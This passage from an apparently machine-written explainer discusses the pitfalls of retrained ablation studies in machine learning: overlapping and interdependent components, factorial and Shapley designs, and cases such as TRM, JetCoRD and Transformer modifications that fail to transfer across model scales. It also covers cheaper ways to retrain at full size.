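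The written plan also shows where the study changed direction. Saha Roy planned to base the main claim on coding performance but found no detectable difference between MISTILL and ordinary distillation at the same numerical precision, so the paper bases its claims on recovery instead. Saha Roy also reports dropping a planned loss term that did harm and trying weights below the planned range for the remaining terms.

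Not every written expectation was a real prediction. According to the plan, the gain in a run with weaker supervision would shrink along with the drop in performance, "or not". Any result would have fitted this expectation, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the outcome could not support or weaken the explanation.

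## What can a retrained ablation still get wrong?

A team can misread a retrained ablation even if it writes down its predictions, tunes every variant separately and trains plenty of seeds. The result holds for one surrounding design, codebase and model size, but researchers often report it as a fact about the component itself.

### Parts that overlap and parts that need each other

Suppose a team adds two parts to a network that reads long documents. Part A stores earlier passages, and part B lets the network read further back in the text. Either part alone raises the average score from 70 to 75, and using both also gives 75 because they supply the same information. The table compares this case with one where the two parts help only when used together and one where each part helps independently.

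| Parts included | Same job | Only work together | Separate contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A only | 75 | 70 | 72.5 |
| B only | 75 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Both | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Loss from leaving out A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gain from adding only A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

When two parts, A and B, do the same job, removing either one alone doesn't lower the score. A team that tests one part at a time could decide that both are useless, delete both and lose 5 points. Retraining can hide the overlap more thoroughly than post-hoc ablation, because a network trained without A can learn to rely on B throughout training. The unchanged score is also no evidence against the team's explanation of how A works, since A may work exactly as they claim.

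When the parts work only together, leaving out either one loses the full 5-point gain. The two losses add up to 10 points, twice the total gain. A team that instead adds each part to the baseline separately sees no benefit and might discard both.

A quick check is to add up the performance lost when each part is removed alone and compare that sum with the total gain. A sum far below the total suggests that the parts overlap, and a sum far above it suggests that they depend on each other. With many parts, these effects can cancel, so a match doesn't prove that the parts are independent. If several parts look useless when removed one at a time, the team should also train a model without any of them.

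### How many combinations to train

Each design in the next table needs a different number of configurations, and the team has to train each configuration with several seeds.

| Design | Configurations for k parts | 3 parts | 6 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | k + 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Add one in | k + 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Both of these | 2k + 2 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Full factorial, or exact Shapley values | 2ᵏ | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
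| Shapley values from 10 random orders | at most 10(k − 1) + 2 | 8 | 52 | 92 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory. It is the average of what a part adds over all the orders in which the team could add the parts. Papillon and Miolane (2026), in *TopoSHAP*, give the usual formula, here with k parts:

φ(A) = Σ [s! (k − s − 1)! / k!] × [score(S with A) − score(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and s is the number of parts in S. The Shapley values of all the parts add up to the total gain, which makes them convenient for dividing credit. But part A's value is 2.5 in all three cases above, so, as with a main effect, we can't use it to distinguish overlap from dependence. We can use the interaction, which is −5, +5 and 0 in the three cases.

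In a full factorial design, every run helps to measure the effect of every part. With six parts and one run of each combination, each main effect is the difference between the average score of the 32 runs with that part and the 32 without it. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of that difference is 0.125. A leave-one-out design with about the same number of runs has nine seeds for each of seven configurations, and its standard error is 0.24.

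The team can halve the number of training runs by training only the 32 combinations that contain an even number of parts. This is enough to estimate all six main effects and all 15 interactions between pairs, provided that interactions among four or more parts are negligible. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) offer some support for that assumption in *HyperSHAP*. They studied training settings rather than network parts, and measured how performance changes when any subset of the settings is switched from default to tuned values. Interactions among larger groups occurred, but single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement.

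### Two changes to the Tiny Recursive Model

In *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion*, Qasim and Zhang (2025) used a two-by-two design to test two ways to speed up the training of TRM, the simplified successor to HRM. Their depth curriculum starts with 6 layers' worth of computation per round, moves to 20 and ends with the usual 42. Their loss weighting gives each of the 16 rounds 0.7 times the weight of the previous round. The table shows accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme after 30,000 epochs.

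| | Equal loss weights | Decreasing loss weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth throughout | 85.14% | 78.63% |
| Depth curriculum | 85.47% | 82.76% |

The curriculum adds 0.33 points by itself and 4.13 points when the loss weighting is also used, so the interaction is 3.80 points. A leave-one-out ablation of the combined method would have measured only the larger gain. Most of that gain seems to come from limiting the harm done by the loss weighting, which lowers the score by 6.5 points by itself and by 2.7 points with the curriculum.

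Qasim and Zhang used a single seed, 42, and report no repeats. An interaction calculated from four single runs has a standard error twice the standard deviation between seeds. If TRM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the 95 percent interval around the interaction is about ±3.9 points, which would just include zero.

The two curriculum runs also seem to have been measured at different stages of their schedules. The combined method's score matches a checkpoint from a longer run of 50,000 epochs. Qasim and Zhang say that this run switched to full depth at 30,000 epochs, when its accuracy dipped from 84.3 to 82.76 percent. The curriculum-only run had completed its schedule by then. Part of the apparent interaction may therefore come from the timing of the measurements.

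### When there is almost no gain to divide

In *JetCoRD*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of two architectural parts and found almost no effect attributable to either. Their network classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, by the kind of particle that produced them. It makes small corrections to the outputs of two existing, frozen classifiers. One part, the class hint, feeds an existing classifier's prediction into the network. The other, the gate, controls how much of the correction is applied.

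| Version | Seeds | Accuracy, ATLAS data | Accuracy, JetClass data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 3 | 73.950 ± 0.089 | 86.041 ± 0.017 |
| Class hint only | 3 | 73.941 ± 0.008 | 86.055 ± 0.006 |
| Gate only | 3 | 73.913 ± 0.018 | 86.056 ± 0.001 |
| Both parts | 10 | 73.935 ± 0.019 | 86.064 ± 0.005 |

On JetClass, the averages rise as the researchers add parts, but they span only 0.023 points, little more than the seed-to-seed spread of the version with neither part. On ATLAS, the version with neither part has the highest average. The interaction on JetClass is −0.006 with a standard error of about 0.011, which is too imprecise to tell whether the parts overlap or help each other. Running more seeds of the version with neither part would improve the estimate most, because that version varies the most and has only three runs. Gao and colleagues describe the architecture as a modest refinement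 rather than the main mechanism.

However, more seeds would probably not reveal a useful gain in accuracy. Gao and colleagues also trained new classifiers directly on the frozen classifiers' internal outputs to see how much accuracy any correction could add. The best of these reached 73.64 percent on ATLAS and 86.00 percent on JetClass, slightly below the frozen classifiers' 73.93 and 86.03 percent. Running such a check first can keep a team from running ablations to explain a gain that doesn't exist.

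The gate did matter on another measure, how well the networks reject other jets when looking for two kinds of Higgs boson decay. With the gate switched off after training, they were about 8 percent worse than the frozen classifier for one decay and about 14 percent worse for the other. These networks were trained with the gate, so a network trained without it might do better.

### Gains that depend on the rest of the design

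Interactions are also common among well-established parts of language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much improvements reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss, so a factor of 2 means half the computation. They reverted four features of a small modern Transformer to older versions: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. The factors from reverting each feature separately multiply to 3.55, but reverting all four together gave a factor of only 1.33.

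That contrast is probably too strong, because the separate factors come from models of one size, while the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs for the joint comparison, the factor was 2.7, still below 3.55. This suggests that modern parts work well together and that putting one old part among them does extra damage. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

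A component that helps in one design can also fail to help in another. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept either the parameter count or the computation roughly equal, with a few exceptions. Most modifications did not meaningfully improve performance.

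The modifications that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly. Some came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used, and the researchers suggest that gains may depend heavily on implementation details. But model size may also explain the gains from these designs. Two were mixtures of experts with 648 million and 1.1 billion parameters. A third, the Synthesizer, had its lowest loss in versions with 243 million and 292 million parameters.

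To rule out coding errors, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They kept the training settings fixed, arguing that a useful modification should not need special tuning. The fixed settings probably favoured the standard model. In their one tuning study, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60 percent of the gap to the standard model's 2.182, although the best configurations also used a slightly larger model.

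*Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper about a contest to train the best small language model, reports that most architectural changes look promising in isolation but fail in an already competitive system. A possible explanation is that a strong system already contains something that has the same effect as the new component. A gain over a weak baseline can therefore be real and correctly explained but not carry over to a stronger baseline.

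### Do small models predict large ones?

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 20 designs, including the baseline, with 1.2 billion parameters each and scored them on twelve tests. The baseline's score had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. Only two modifications were significantly better than the baseline after a Bonferroni correction.

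They then trained some of the designs at 3 billion parameters. One of the two winners, HybridNorm, became unstable and failed with all three seeds. Seven other modifications that had looked better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters still did, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and two that had been clearly worse stayed worse. The order of the seven changed a lot, and the one that had ranked first among all the designs at the smaller size came sixth.

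These results suggest that a small-scale ablation can often predict whether a component helps, but not which component will help most. The evidence on ranking is thin. The correlation of −0.27 between the two rankings comes from only seven modifications, most of them run with a single seed, and could easily be chance. The seven gains at the larger size also share a single baseline run, so an unusually poor baseline run would inflate them all. Zhao and colleagues did not retune any design, and HybridNorm might train well with other settings.

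Small models can be harder to tune than larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many random settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Random search would therefore need about 13 tries on average to find a setting that good for the smaller model, and about four for the larger. An ablation that tries only a handful of settings on a tiny model may mostly measure how lucky each variant was in its tuning.

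With enough tuning, Lourie and colleagues found that loss falls predictably even in tiny models:

loss = E + a/p^α + b/d^β

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. This pattern did not appear with 4 settings per size but was accurate with 256. Such a search is practical because one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

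Extending the curve to much larger models is riskier. Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers that normalise signals before each block (pre-norm) with ones that normalise them afterwards (post-norm), and pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually do better if each design had its own E, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. Small models are too far from E to show which prediction is right. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. Such tuning difficulty may be a useful warning, because HybridNorm uses post-norm in half of its blocks and Zhao and colleagues blame this for its failure.

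Some components gain value with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design for sequences, and fitted a curve to each:

loss − E = A × C^−α

C is the training computation, and α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's at the same loss. It grows roughly as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times to 29 times at a lower target loss. A small ablation would have found a real benefit but greatly underestimated its size in large models.

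Researchers also have to choose which measure to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if their losses are equal, and their own two designs fit this pattern on several tasks. Zhao and colleagues found an exception in sigmoid attention, a modification that raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Measuring only the loss at a small size would have missed most of the damage.

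### Cheaper ways to retrain at full size

When size itself matters, a team can keep the full-size model and reduce the training instead. The simplest way is to stop every run early, but this puts components that help late in training at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues ran each design five times, for an eighth of the full training each time. At that point, a mixture of softmaxes, which combines several sets of word probabilities, had a higher loss than the standard model (2.227 against 2.182). By the end of full training, its loss was lower (1.821 against 1.838). In the TRM study, the combined method trailed the baseline by 2.4 points at 30,000 epochs and by 0.3 at 50,000.

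Another option is to branch from a midpoint. The team trains the full model halfway, makes a copy for each component, removes that component from its copy, and finishes training all the copies along with the original. For six components, this takes as much compute as four full runs instead of seven. Branching can bias the measured loss in either direction. Each copy starts with weights that were trained with the component present, so it may not recover fully after the removal, and the loss will look too large. But if the component contributes mainly early in training, the copy keeps the benefit and the loss will look too small. For example, some of the heads that support few-shot learning begin as induction heads, so blocking induction halfway through training could miss its contribution. The branches also share one seed for the first half, so they show less of the variation between runs.

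Recovery training takes even less compute. The team finishes training the full model, removes a component and trains a little longer. With six components and 10 percent extra training for each, plus the same extra training for the intact model as a control, the total is 1.7 full runs. Recovery training usually leaves more of the post-hoc damage in place than a midpoint branch does. In Xu and colleagues' pruning experiments, for example, it would have overstated the value of the missing layers by 1.8 points, compared with training from scratch on the same total amount of text. For methods that could delete individual weights, it would have slightly understated the value of what they removed.

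The substitute for a retrained ablation that takes the least compute is to switch off components in a model that is already trained. Papillon and Miolane do this with networks for data such as molecules, in which separate modules handle different relations between atoms, bonds and rings. They briefly train one model containing all the modules, then measure its accuracy with modules switched off in every combination, of which there are 2,048 for 11 modules. They warn that if two modules carry equally useful information, the model may rely on only one of them, so the scores can't show which modules a new model would need. They therefore use the scores only to shortlist designs, which they fully train before choosing between them.
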